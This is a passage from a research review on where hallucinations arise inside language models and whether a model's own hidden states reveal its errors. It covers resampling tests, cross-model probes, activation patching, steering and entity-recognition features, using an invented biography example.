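There seems to be no direct replication on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest large study is *PHRBench* (2026), which gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, science and coding questions accompanied by a false statement. Accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower on average than with a true statement, and 16.9 points lower for GPT-5.2. Replies that corrected the false statement and reached the right answer were fairly rare. But the researchers put the false statements in the prompt, so the models weren't responding to their own mistakes. Some of the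 gap could also come from the true statements raising accuracy, because the comparison wasn't with the questions alone.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes something closer to snowballing in GPT-OSS-20B. While reasoning about an award, the model generated "maybe in 2005", then generated made-up details that supported that date, and its wording became more confident. This is one example and not a measured rate, but it suggests that reasoning before answering can move the early commitment into the reasoning instead of removing it.

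### Resampling from successive points

A researcher can look for the moment directly by cutting a reply at successive points and letting the model continue from each:

1. Keep the exact tokens of the prompt and of the reply that contains the error.
2. Cut the reply at several points, from before its first word to just after the first wrong token.
3. Sample perhaps 100 continuations from each point, with the original sampling settings.
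4. Label whether each continuation gets the fact right, gets it wrong or doesn't mention it.
5. Find where the share of wrong continuations rises most.

For Varga's prize, the results might look like this:

| Text so far | False title | Right title | No title | Wrong, if there is a title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 2 | 92 | 75% |
| … She won | 24 | 8 | 68 | 75% |
| … She won the 1987 prize | 45 | 15 | 40 | 75% |
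| … She won the 1987 prize for | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% |
| … She won the 1987 prize for Mosses | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In this invented case, the error becomes likely well before "Mosses", but the last column stays at 75% until the model draws that word. The earlier words made the model more likely to name a book, but no worse at naming the right one. The model's knowledge of Varga's books was already weak before the reply began, and the sentence only revealed this. A jump in the last column at "1987" would have meant that the year itself made a wrong title more likely.

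Akarlar's experiment resembles this test but resamples only from the prompt. In 23 of the 25 prompts he analysed for timing, the model's predictions for correct and hallucinated replies diverged right after the first generated token, the earliest point they could differ, since all replies to a prompt start from the same state. Many of the prompts also stop just before the answer, as in "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", so the first token is often the answer itself. The result provides little evidence about where errors begin in a long biography.

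Resampling has a built-in bias if researchers use it only on replies that went wrong. Let r be the chance that a continuation contains the error:

r(text so far) = sum over possible next tokens of probability × r(text so far + that token)

After "for", the risk of error r is 0.75. Drawing "Mosses", "Flora" or "Plants" raises it to 1, and drawing "Ferns" lowers it to 0, so the average after the draw is still 0.75. In any reply that ends in an error, r must rise somewhere, even if the only cause was an unlucky draw. Researchers should therefore also resample from correct replies. If "She won the 1987 prize for" raises r in those replies too, the commitment is a real source of risk and not just an effect of selecting failed replies.

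The test also requires many continuations. With 100 per cut, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small rises between neighbouring tokens are hard to detect. Cutting one reply at 30 places would already produce 3,000 continuations to label. Researchers can reduce this work by first cutting only at the ends of sentences, then cutting more finely where the share rises.

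To test for snowballing, the researcher replaces "Mosses" with "Ferns", resamples the next sentence, and checks whether the claim about collecting moss disappears. If it does, the later mistake depended on the earlier word. This test changes only the text, so finding out which hidden state carried the effect requires changing the states themselves.

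## Whether the signal belongs to the model that made the error

Before anyone changes a model's hidden states, it is worth checking whether the signal a probe finds in them is specific to that model. Suppose a model writes the wrong birth year for Elsa Varga and a probe on its hidden states flags the error. Showing that the model "knew" the year was wrong takes more than a high AUC. The signal has to concern this particular fact, go beyond what the text reveals, and come from the model that wrote the error, so that another model reading the same text would lack it.

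There are at least three other ways a probe could succeed:

- **Surface cues.** Hidden states encode the words of the text, so a probe can use any clue that a careful reader could. If models often invent exact dates for people with rare names, a probe can learn to flag exact dates next to rare names.
- **Difficulty.** A probe may learn which subjects a model handles badly. Seo and colleagues point out that such a probe could predict an error about Abraham Lincoln even though the model has learned the facts about Lincoln.
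- **The reader's knowledge.** A model that has learned that Varga was born in 1947 may compute something unusual when it processes "1952". Any model that has learned the year could do so, whoever wrote the sentence.

The last explanation applies even when a model processes its own text. Most token-level probes use the model's internal state at the token "52", so a warning could mean only that the model can recognise a wrong year after writing it, not that it had the right year available when it wrote.

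### Other models reading the same text

If the signal existed only in the model that wrote the text, a different model reading the same text should be clearly worse at detecting the errors. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five models. They trained a probe with adapters for each model on that model's own long answers, then tested it on answers by the other four. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. Training the probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers by Llama-3.1-8B instead of Mistral's own also made little difference, with AUCs within 0.02 of each other.

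Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model generated the text, and every probe did better on text from smaller models. Both patterns fit the idea that detection depends largely on which facts the probed model has learned. A larger model has probably learned more of the facts in the text it reads, and text from a larger model may contain true statements that a smaller probed model has never learned. However, larger models also had larger adapters, which could explain part of their probes' better performance.

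These results make it unlikely that detection depends mainly on information found only in the writer's states. A small signal of that kind could still explain the gap of 0.02 to 0.04, but so could the fact that each probe was trained on one model's style and tested on another's. The adapters also make the results harder to interpret, because they train the reading model itself to detect errors and may make up for information it would otherwise lack.

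The similar result from CH-Wang and colleagues is easier to explain. They fed the responses of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 through the 7B and 70B versions and trained new probes on the resulting internal states. Detection didn't differ significantly across the three models. The source document was in the prompt, so any capable model could compare it with the response, and the three models belong to one family. The dialogue test set also had only about 185 replies, too few to rule out a modest difference.

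*Grounding Probes* doesn't use the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. Four open models, called observers, read answers by six models from 2023, including GPT-4, and linear probes on the observers' states had AUCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Leaving one writer's answers out of the training data changed the AUC by no more than about 0.02. Part of the overall AUC comes from recognising error-prone writers, because the share of answers with unsupported content ranged from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral-7B. When the AUC was computed separately for each writer, the best observer averaged 0.857. The study didn't probe the writers' own states, so it doesn't show how much access to them would improve detection.

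Different models reading the same text also seem to encode the signal in related ways. In *HalluWord* (2026), six models that process both images and text read the same ready-made answers from a dataset. The researchers trained a probe on one model, then learned a linear map from another model's states to the first one's, without using any error labels. On the mapped states, the original probe had an average F1 of 84.9% across all 30 pairs of models. The writer's internal state can't explain this agreement. Shared knowledge could explain it, but so could surface cues in the text, since every model encodes the same words.

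### A smaller model reading a larger one

*External Observers May See More Clearly* asks whether another model can find the exact token where an error begins at least as well as the writer can. It uses three writers:

| Writer | Questions | Test tokens | First tokens of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | PsiloQA, with newly generated answers | 10,985 | 265 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | PsiloQA | 32,017 | 707 |
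| Mistral-7B | RAGTruth, with source passages | 11,914 | 57 |

The labels separate an error's first token from its later ones. The researchers mark errors by character position and then convert the marks to each model's tokens, so they can use the same annotation for models with different vocabularies.

For each reading model, they average the states for right and wrong text in every attention and feed-forward block. They keep the five blocks of each kind where the two averages differ most in direction, and join those states into one long vector per token. Five classifiers then predict the labels. The simplest is a small network that scores each token alone. A BiLSTM reads the sequence in both directions. Two more versions, one of which also has an attention layer, add a conditional random field (CRF). The CRF scores whole sequences of labels, which discourages impossible ones, such as a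 sequence that marks a later token of an error without marking a first token. The last classifier passes the vectors through BERT, an older language model, before a CRF.

The next table gives F1 for the first token of an error in SmolLM2's answers. The "random blocks" column comes from a later check in which the researchers picked the ten blocks at random.

| Classifier | SmolLM2 on itself | SmolLM2 on itself, random blocks | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
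|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token alone | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| BiLSTM | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| BiLSTM with CRF | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| BiLSTM with attention and CRF | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| BERT with CRF | 0.33 | not tested | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The outside readers scored higher than SmolLM2 in almost every comparison that didn't use the random blocks. The random blocks raised SmolLM2's own scores above Qwen's with all four classifiers tested, though Gemma 2 still led by 0.03 to 0.05. Different blocks might also raise the outside readers' scores, but the study didn't test this. For the later tokens of an error, SmolLM2 and the outside readers had similar scores.

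The study also reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits rare events better than F1 at a single threshold. On SmolLM2's answers, guessing would score 0.024. The study's method scored 0.330 using SmolLM2's own states with the simplest classifier and 0.362 with BERT, while an earlier detector based on attention values scored 0.371. When Gemma 2 processed the same answers, the attention-based detector scored 0.407 and the study's method scored 0.471.

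Gemma 2 may simply be the more capable model. To test for this, the researchers had SmolLM2 read the answers of the much larger Mistral-7B. Here are the areas under the precision–recall curve for first tokens, where guessing gives 0.005:

| Classifier | Mistral on itself | SmolLM2 on Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Each token alone | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| BiLSTM | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| BiLSTM with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
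| BiLSTM with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The small reader, SmolLM2, does better than Mistral only with the three classifiers that use a CRF, which are also the only ones trained differently for the two models. The researchers scaled the CRF's inputs to favour the rare first-token label for SmolLM2, but not for Mistral reading itself. On F1, SmolLM2 never beat Mistral, with a best score of 0.27 against 0.28. The researchers warn that the comparison is based on one pair of models, one random seed and 57 first tokens.

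"About as good" is therefore a fairer description than "better". Even so, a model with a quarter of the parameters performed nearly as well as the writer, which counts against the view that a writer's states are the best place to find where its errors begin. Mistral's answers came with source passages that any reader could check. SmolLM2's didn't, so Gemma 2 must have relied on its own knowledge or on cues in the text. The study has no text-only detector that could separate these explanations.

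### What the text alone gives away

A detector that reads only the text can outperform a probe on the model's hidden states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had Qwen3 models write the conclusions of logical arguments, which two stronger language models judged. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on its hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are visible in the text. In predictions made before the answer began, four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, also beat every hidden-state probe when tested on new argument structures.

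Errors in biographies are seldom so visible, so the same ten features would probably do much worse on Varga's birth year. The study's point about labels applies more directly to biographies. When the researchers judged correctness by matching keywords instead, the labels partly reflected the answer's wording, so any representation of that wording could predict them.

To remove such cues, Villuri and colleagues asked models to judge statements rather than write them. In one task, an ant moves around a grid and the statement gives its final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the statement alone doesn't reveal whether it is true, and a probe that saw only the statement had an AUC of exactly 0.500. A probe on the smallest Qwen3 model had an AUC of 0.704 on paths of two or three moves and 0.581 on paths of four to six.

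Hidden states can therefore hold information about correctness that the wording lacks, at least when the problem is within the model's ability. But the researchers supplied the statements, so this is evidence that hidden states hold such information when a model reads an error. It doesn't show that they also hold it when the model makes an error itself.

Some of what probes find can also be read from the model's output scores. In another task, the same small model answered "YES" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed, though only half of the conclusions did. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" gave 0.887. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the hidden states.

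*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) looked for surface cues in existing benchmarks. HaluEval's false answers come from a model instructed to write them, and a simple measure of word overlap with the reference answer detected them with an AUC of 0.98. On RAGTruth and HaluBench, two benchmarks of freely written answers, the same measure did no better than guessing. Trained probes still reached an AUC of about 0.91 on HaluBench, so word overlap can't explain their success there.

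On RAGTruth, however, all 22 methods in *PARALLAX* had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57, far below the 0.879 to 0.894 in *Grounding Probes*. A likely reason is that *PARALLAX* used only 400 RAGTruth answers for training and 100 for testing, while *Grounding Probes* trained on 15,090. When trained on 5,000 answers, the probes in *Grounding Probes* reached only 0.73 to 0.80. A probe's failure after training on 400 examples is therefore weak evidence that the states contain nothing useful.

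Word overlap is also a crude control because it can't learn which kinds of detail tend to be wrong. In *Grounding Probes*, answer length alone had an AUC of 0.664, but comparing only answers of similar length lowered the best probe's AUC only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881. A detector trained to mark unsupported words, using only the text and the source, had an AUC of 0.864. Averaging its scores with the probe's raised the AUC to 0.924, so the two methods pick up partly different things, though the probe's hidden states still come from an observer model that wrote none of the answers.

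### From one kind of task to another

If a model had a general internal sign of being wrong, a probe that found it in one kind of text should find it in others. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either short trivia answers or long-form answers. When tested on long-form answers, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 AUC lower than the probes trained on long-form answers, however many training examples they had. When tested on trivia answers, the probes trained on long-form answers scored less than 0.05 below the trivia-trained ones.

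A probe trained on trivia answers evidently doesn't learn everything it needs for long text. A long answer mixes names, dates and numbers in many kinds of sentence, whereas each trivia answer has one labelled entity. The gap is larger than the usual drop in performance from changing the writer, which suggests that these probes depend more on the kind of text than on who wrote it. The comparison is loose because the tests with different writers used adapters and these tests didn't.

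Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of transfer in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They used four Mistral and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten datasets, covering subjects including trivia, mathematics, common sense and film reviews. They first showed that probes detect errors best from the model's internal states at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. For one Mistral model on trivia, a probe had an AUC of 0.85 there and 0.71 at the last token of the response.

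They then trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. The team reported the larger of the AUC and 1 minus the AUC, which counted a reversed signal as a success. Most scores were above 0.5, but none could have fallen below it. The team then subtracted the AUC of a simple score based on the model's outputs, the lowest logit (the raw score before the softmax) among the answer's tokens. In most cases the probes had little or no advantage over it.

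The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals of truthfulness and no universal one. Their results are evidence against a single direction that any probe will find after training on one dataset. They don't establish that each skill has its own internal error signal, because a probe that had learned which trivia questions are hard would also transfer to other trivia and fail on film reviews. More varied training data may also help probes transfer, since the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers and trivia worked fairly well on mathematics.

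Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues rules out question difficulty as an explanation. They sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one the probe scored as most likely to be right. A probe that only detects hard questions couldn't choose between answers to the same question. Selecting answers with the probe improved accuracy on all three tasks tested, and by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer.

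This supports a limited version of "the model knew". When a model processes its own candidate answers, its states can contain information that would lead to better choices than its sampling makes. But the experiment didn't test a probe on another model reading the same 30 answers. If that probe picked equally well, the information would be ordinary knowledge about the world that both models had learned.

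### Questions on which the models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) report the clearest evidence of a signal specific to one model. They trained probes to predict, from the hidden state at the end of a question, whether a given model would answer it correctly. Some probes used that model's own states, and others used the states of a different model reading the same question. The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

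On complete test sets, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions. If Llama has never learned an obscure date, Qwen probably hasn't either, so a sign of ignorance in Qwen's states also predicts Llama's error. The team therefore used the same trained probes to look separately at questions that only one model answered correctly.

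On those questions, a model's own states predicted its errors better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. After the team added the larger Qwen-3-32B, the gain on trivia ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 AUC across the four models. This gain was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth. In mathematics, a model's own states had no consistent advantage, perhaps because the difficulty of a calculation depends more on the problem than on what the model has memorised.

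The size of this advantage is hard to interpret because the test used only questions on which the models disagreed. Llama got those questions wrong, so any sign in Qwen's states that Qwen will answer correctly misleads the outside probe and lowers its score. But the sign can mislead the probe only if it is specific to Qwen, so the result still suggests that some of these states carry model-specific information about recall. The probes used only the question, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's states indicate which word of its later answer is wrong.

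### Controls that would decide it

No experiment described here combines all the necessary controls. A suitable one could use birth years in biographies:

1. Collect right and wrong years written by model A. Match the people on profession, country, century and how often they appear on the web, so that neither the topic nor fame gives the answer away.
2. In separate sessions, ask A for each birth year several times, in different words and without the biography. Count the year as known only if A is right every time. Do the same with a second model, B.
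3. Train one classifier on visible features only, such as word frequency, sentence length and position. A pretrained language model won't do for this step, because it may have learned the birth years itself.
4. Feed the same text through A and B, and train a probe on each model's states with the same examples, labels and tuning.
5. Test whether adding A's states to the text features and B's states improves detection. Then add the states of a third model, C, in place of A's. An extra reader may help whoever it is, so the useful comparison is between A and C.
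6. Repeat the test with the state just before the year's first wrong token, where no reader has yet seen the error.

The explanations predict different results:

| If the probe relies on | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Surface cues | The text classifier does about as well as the probes |
| Difficulty | The probes lose most of their accuracy once the people are matched |
| The reader's knowledge | B does well on years B knows and poorly on the rest, whatever A knows |
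| A's own state | Adding A's states helps more than adding C's, even on years B and C both know |

The most informative errors are years that A can demonstrably recall but got wrong in the biography. If A's probe separates them from years that A can recall and wrote correctly, missing knowledge can't explain the separation. Such errors may be rare, particularly at low temperatures, so the researcher might have to sample many biographies of the same people.

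The test also needs to be large, because the gap may be only about 0.02. With 500 wrong and 500 right years, an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.012. Scoring the same years with every probe makes the comparison more precise, but a few thousand examples would be safer. Obeso and colleagues have released labelled answers from their five models. A researcher could run the text-only and second-reader comparisons on those answers without any new labelling, and would need new questions only to find out which facts each model knows.

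## From predicting an error to explaining it

A hidden state can predict an error without causing it. For example, a probe might flag Elsa Varga's birth year as a likely error only because her name is rare. Erasing the "rare name" signal from the hidden state wouldn't give the model the right year, so the error would probably remain.

To show that a state caused an error, a researcher has to change the state, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the false words change. The two usual methods are patching and steering.

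### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on a text where it goes wrong.
2. Run it on a closely matched text where it gets the fact right, and save the hidden states.
3. Repeat the wrong run, but at one layer and one token, replace the hidden state with the saved one.
4. Let the model compute everything that follows from the replaced state.
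5. Compare the output with that of the original wrong run, then repeat for other layers and tokens.

Researchers often measure the change in the model's scores for the two candidate words, because sampled words vary by chance. In the earlier example, the score for "47" was 0.2 below the score for "52". Suppose it is 1.8 above in a matched run where the model gets the year right, and 0.8 above after patching. The two runs differ by 2.0 and the patch moves the gap by 1.0, so it recovers half of the difference.

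Patching in the opposite direction, from the wrong run into the right one, tests whether a state is enough to produce the error. Both directions need controls. Patching in a state from an unrelated text tests whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. Patching nothing should leave the output unchanged. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why instructions to avoid a word can backfire, includes this second check.

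Steering doesn't need a second run. It adds a fixed vector to the hidden state:

new state = old state + α × v

Here v is a direction and α sets how far to push the state along it. One common choice for v is the average state for wrong answers minus the average for right ones. With that choice, a negative α pushes the state towards "right". Another common choice is a probe's weight vector.

A fall in the probe's score doesn't show that steering worked. In the earlier three-number example, the probe assigned the state (2, −1, 0.5) a 73% chance of being wrong. Subtracting the probe's weights, (0.8, −0.4, 1), gives (1.2, −0.6, −0.5), which lowers the probability to 31%. This drop follows from the arithmetic and would happen even if the model then wrote exactly the same text.

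Most token-level probes read the state at "52". Changing that state can affect the rest of the biography but not the year, which has already been generated. To change the year, a researcher has to intervene at "19" or earlier.

### Why natural errors resist these methods

Patching is easiest with constructed questions. A researcher can ask when LeBron James was born, then replace his name with an invented player's and keep every other word the same. It also helps if the answer is a single token. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026), a patching study of conflicts between images and text, concentrates on errors about objects because their answers are short and unambiguous.

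An error in a biography has no matched correct run to compare it with. The model may have written another person's birth year correctly, but that sentence follows a different request and different text, and the year may be at a different position. An internal state copied from that run would also carry information about the other person's name, profession and century, so any change in the output could come from that information.

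A single wrong word can also have several causes. Suppose the biography has already mentioned Varga's sister Anna, who was born in 1952, and many of the model's training texts confuse the two. The model might then write "1952" because of the earlier mention, because of what it learned, or both. If either cause is enough on its own, removing one will leave the year unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the removed cause played no part.

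Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems with natural errors in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* They studied a web agent, a model that operates websites through actions such as clicking and typing. At each step on a live website, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received a list of the possible actions, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose weren't on the list. For example, it might try to type into a search box that the page didn't have. These errors are unsupported by the prompt rather than false about the world.

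The team tried to build matched pairs by taking a step where the agent had chosen a valid action and deleting that action from the list. This produced a hallucination in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs were too different to compare. Scrambling the list with random noise changed the agent's choice only when the list was the agent's only source for that choice. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its record of earlier actions.

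They also couldn't trace the errors to a small part of the model. The best combination of changes to attention heads (the units that make up each attention step) and feed-forward layers fixed 8.9% of the hallucinated actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones.

### Making a matched run

One way to get a matched run is to return to the text just before the error and resample until the right word appears. For Varga's birth year, that text is "born in Szeged in 19", and the model gives the correct "47" a probability of 0.40, so resampling takes two or three attempts on average. If the model were confidently wrong and gave "47" a probability of 0.02, it would take about 50.

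This pair of runs can show how a wrong year affects later sentences, but not why the wrong year was so probable. Every hidden state through "19" is identical in the two runs, so patching any of these from one run into the other changes nothing. The runs first differ at "52" and "47", after the model has sampled the year.

Answering that second question requires two runs that differ before the error. A researcher could resample from further back and look for replies that reach the same words, "born in Szeged in 19", by different routes. If "47" is much more probable in replies that don't mention Anna, patching between the two kinds of reply could show which states carry her influence. The pair to use depends on the question:

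| The two runs | Where they first differ | What patching can test |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, then a different draw | at the wrong word | how the error affects later text |
| Same request, different earlier sentences | before the wrong word | whether the earlier text made the error likelier |
| Same question, different name | at the name | how the model's treatment of the name affects its answer |

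Akarlar used the first kind of pair, taking right and wrong replies to the same prompt from a small Qwen model and patching between them just after the first generated token. Each layer had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. Copying a state from a right run into a wrong one corrected the reply in up to 33.3% of trials, compared with 10.4% for running the prompt again. Copying a state from a wrong run into a right one made the reply wrong in up to 87.5%. Akarlar concludes that a model easily starts hallucinating but is hard to correct once it has.

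The evidence for this is weak. The 33.3% was the best result from 28 layers, and the average was 16.0%, not far above the 12.5% achieved with a state from an unrelated prompt. Results for the same layer and token also varied a lot between parts of the study. At layer 20, the correction rate was 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% in three tests, and the 87.5% corruption rate fell to 58.3% when measured again.

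Akarlar also doesn't report a suitable baseline for the corruption rate, which would be how often a correct run goes wrong when the model resamples from the same point without a patch. Since only 10.4% of fresh replies to these prompts were correct, many of the "corrupted" replies might have gone wrong anyway.

### Errors tied to real knowledge

Some errors may have no separate mechanism, because the model produces them in the same way as correct answers. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, divide errors into two kinds. An associated hallucination draws on what the model has learned about the subject, such as giving Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city he has strong links to. An unassociated hallucination, such as giving it as Tokyo, does not draw on that knowledge.

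The team turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 unfinished sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete them. To see how much each answer depended on the subject, they corrupted the model's processing of the subject's name or blocked attention from the end of the sentence to the name. This changed the model's output probabilities a lot for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors.

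That result is partly circular, because the team had sorted the errors by how much they relied on the model's representation of the subject. The other tests are more informative. These are the results for Llama:

| | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sentences | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Size of the name's hidden states, relative to correct answers | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 in the first layer, lower in the middle layers |
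| Similarity between final-token states at layer 25 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |
| AUC of a probe separating these errors from correct answers | – | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Refusals after training on unassociated errors | 29.5% | 28% | 82% |

The third row compares the states at the last word before the answer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. In unassociated errors, little information about the subject reaches this position, so sentences with the same wording end in similar states and cluster. The states for correct answers and associated errors depend on the particular subject, so they spread out and the two groups overlap. The probe results for Mistral were similar, with AUCs of 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones.

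For the last row, the team trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had got right. It then refused most new questions that led to unassociated errors. But it refused questions that led to associated errors no more often than those it answered correctly, so the training had evidently taught it to recognise unfamiliar subjects rather than false answers. Training on associated errors instead worked poorly for both kinds of error, with refusal rates of 33% and 23.5%.

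The subject's familiarity seems to explain much of the difference. Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For popular subjects, the share of associated errors rose to 14%. A probe that works well on obscure people may therefore miss errors about famous people, and more readers are likely to see those errors.

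The paper's title still overstates the result. An AUC of 0.69 is well above guessing, so the states contain some information about associated errors. The main probe also uses the state just before the answer, whereas the probes of Orgad and colleagues worked best at the answer itself. All the prompts were constructed, and the team says its analysis doesn't extend to long-form writing, where the balance between the two kinds of error could be very different.

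### A push that corrected nothing

If a probe's direction caused errors, pushing the hidden state along it should correct some of them. Roy and colleagues tested this on the seven models and 500 trivia questions they had used to test detection. They took the difference between the average hidden states for wrong and right answers and added it to the hidden state at the end of the question, at the layer where the probe worked best. They tried six strengths, three in each direction, up to three standard deviations of the normal activations.

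Steering did not correct any of the wrong answers in any model at any strength. The result was the same when steering at the final layer instead, and when the models sampled their answers rather than always taking the most probable token.

Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction might accompany errors without causing them, or that a push at a single layer and token might be the wrong kind of intervention. Two other explanations are at least as plausible.

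First, the models may not have learned the answers. The smallest got only 10% to 13% of the questions right, and a single direction used for every question can't supply hundreds of different missing facts. At best, it could make the model more careful. But the test required an exact match with the right answer, so switching from a false answer to "I don't know" would count as a failure.

Second, the intervention or the scoring may have been faulty. The seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers, so testing six strengths meant more than 14,000 attempts. A disturbance large enough to change many answers would probably produce a few right ones by luck. With sampling, even rerunning the model without steering should correct some wrong answers. Roy and colleagues report only the correction rate, not how many answers changed or how many right ones became wrong, so readers can't tell whether steering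 had any effect.

Other steering experiments support the explanation that missing knowledge is part of the problem. *HACK* separates errors where the model has learned the right answer from errors where it hasn't. On trivia and search questions, steering reduced the first kind but not the second. Steering worked best on the outputs of attention heads. Steering the hidden state, as Roy and colleagues did, clearly reduced factual accuracy and largely cancelled out the benefit.

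Aghzal and colleagues had much more success with their web agent. They trained a probe on the states at the point where the agent starts to name a page element, then steered the agent along the probe's direction at layer 17. This fixed up to 85% of the hallucinated actions and turned 7% of the valid ones into hallucinations. If those rates held for all the actions in the study, hallucinations would fall from about 33% of actions to about 10%.

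Roy and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so the type of model can't explain the contrast. The more likely explanation is the task. The agent's prompt listed every valid action, so the agent didn't have to recall anything, and steering only had to make it choose from the list. Any action on the list also counted as valid, even if it wasn't useful.

Even this success depended on the prompt's format. When the team changed the action list from JSON, a data format, to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The direction evidently captured something about the format as well as the error. It can cause the agent's behaviour under one format without being a general "hallucination direction".

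### Familiar names and the decision to answer

The parts of a model's internal state with the clearest causal effects influence whether it answers a question, not which answer it gives. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these parts with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and many match a recognisable idea.

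The team asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Across all four types, they found one feature that was active mostly on known names and another that was active mostly on unknown ones. For example, the "known" feature responded to *12 Angry Men* and the "unknown" feature to the invented *20 Angry Men*.

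They then steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model with each feature. On sets of 100 questions about unknown entities, pushing along the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time, while pushing along the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the model first declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer when pushed along the "known" feature. Changing the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the "unknown" direction greatly reduced refusals.

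Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism by patching states from questions about known entities into questions about unknown ones. This identified attention heads that carry facts from the name to the end of the question. These heads attended more to known names. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names, which would make it harder for the model to retrieve the facts.

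The pushes were very strong, about twice the length of the hidden state. Random features served as a control. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment used questions built from templates, so it gives little evidence about what happens in the middle of a biography, when the model has already begun writing about the person rather than refusing.

Researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever a user asks something. Features for familiar people and topics suppress this group, which lets the model answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it couldn't find a record of him. After the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model named a sport, apparently at random.

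This mechanism suggests how a natural hallucination could arise. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, so the model may have recognised his name without learning which papers he wrote. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Varga's case could be similar if her name were just familiar enough to prevent a refusal.

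Claude made the Karpathy error without being given a false premise or told to invent anything. But the error was in a single short answer to a question the researchers chose, not in a sample of free writing. The interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity, and some failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude refuse a question about Michael Jordan.

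In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons that respond to a particular entity. Using templated prompts about 200 entities, they found such neurons mainly in early layers, then tested them with causal interventions on short factual questions. These neurons might help explain how a model retrieves facts about one person, but the evidence again comes from constructed questions.

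### H-Neurons

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searched for neurons linked to hallucination in general. A neuron here is one of the numbers a feed-forward network computes before producing its output. The team sampled ten answers from a model to each of many trivia questions, and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They trained a classifier with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, and called the neurons that predicted wrong answers H-Neurons.

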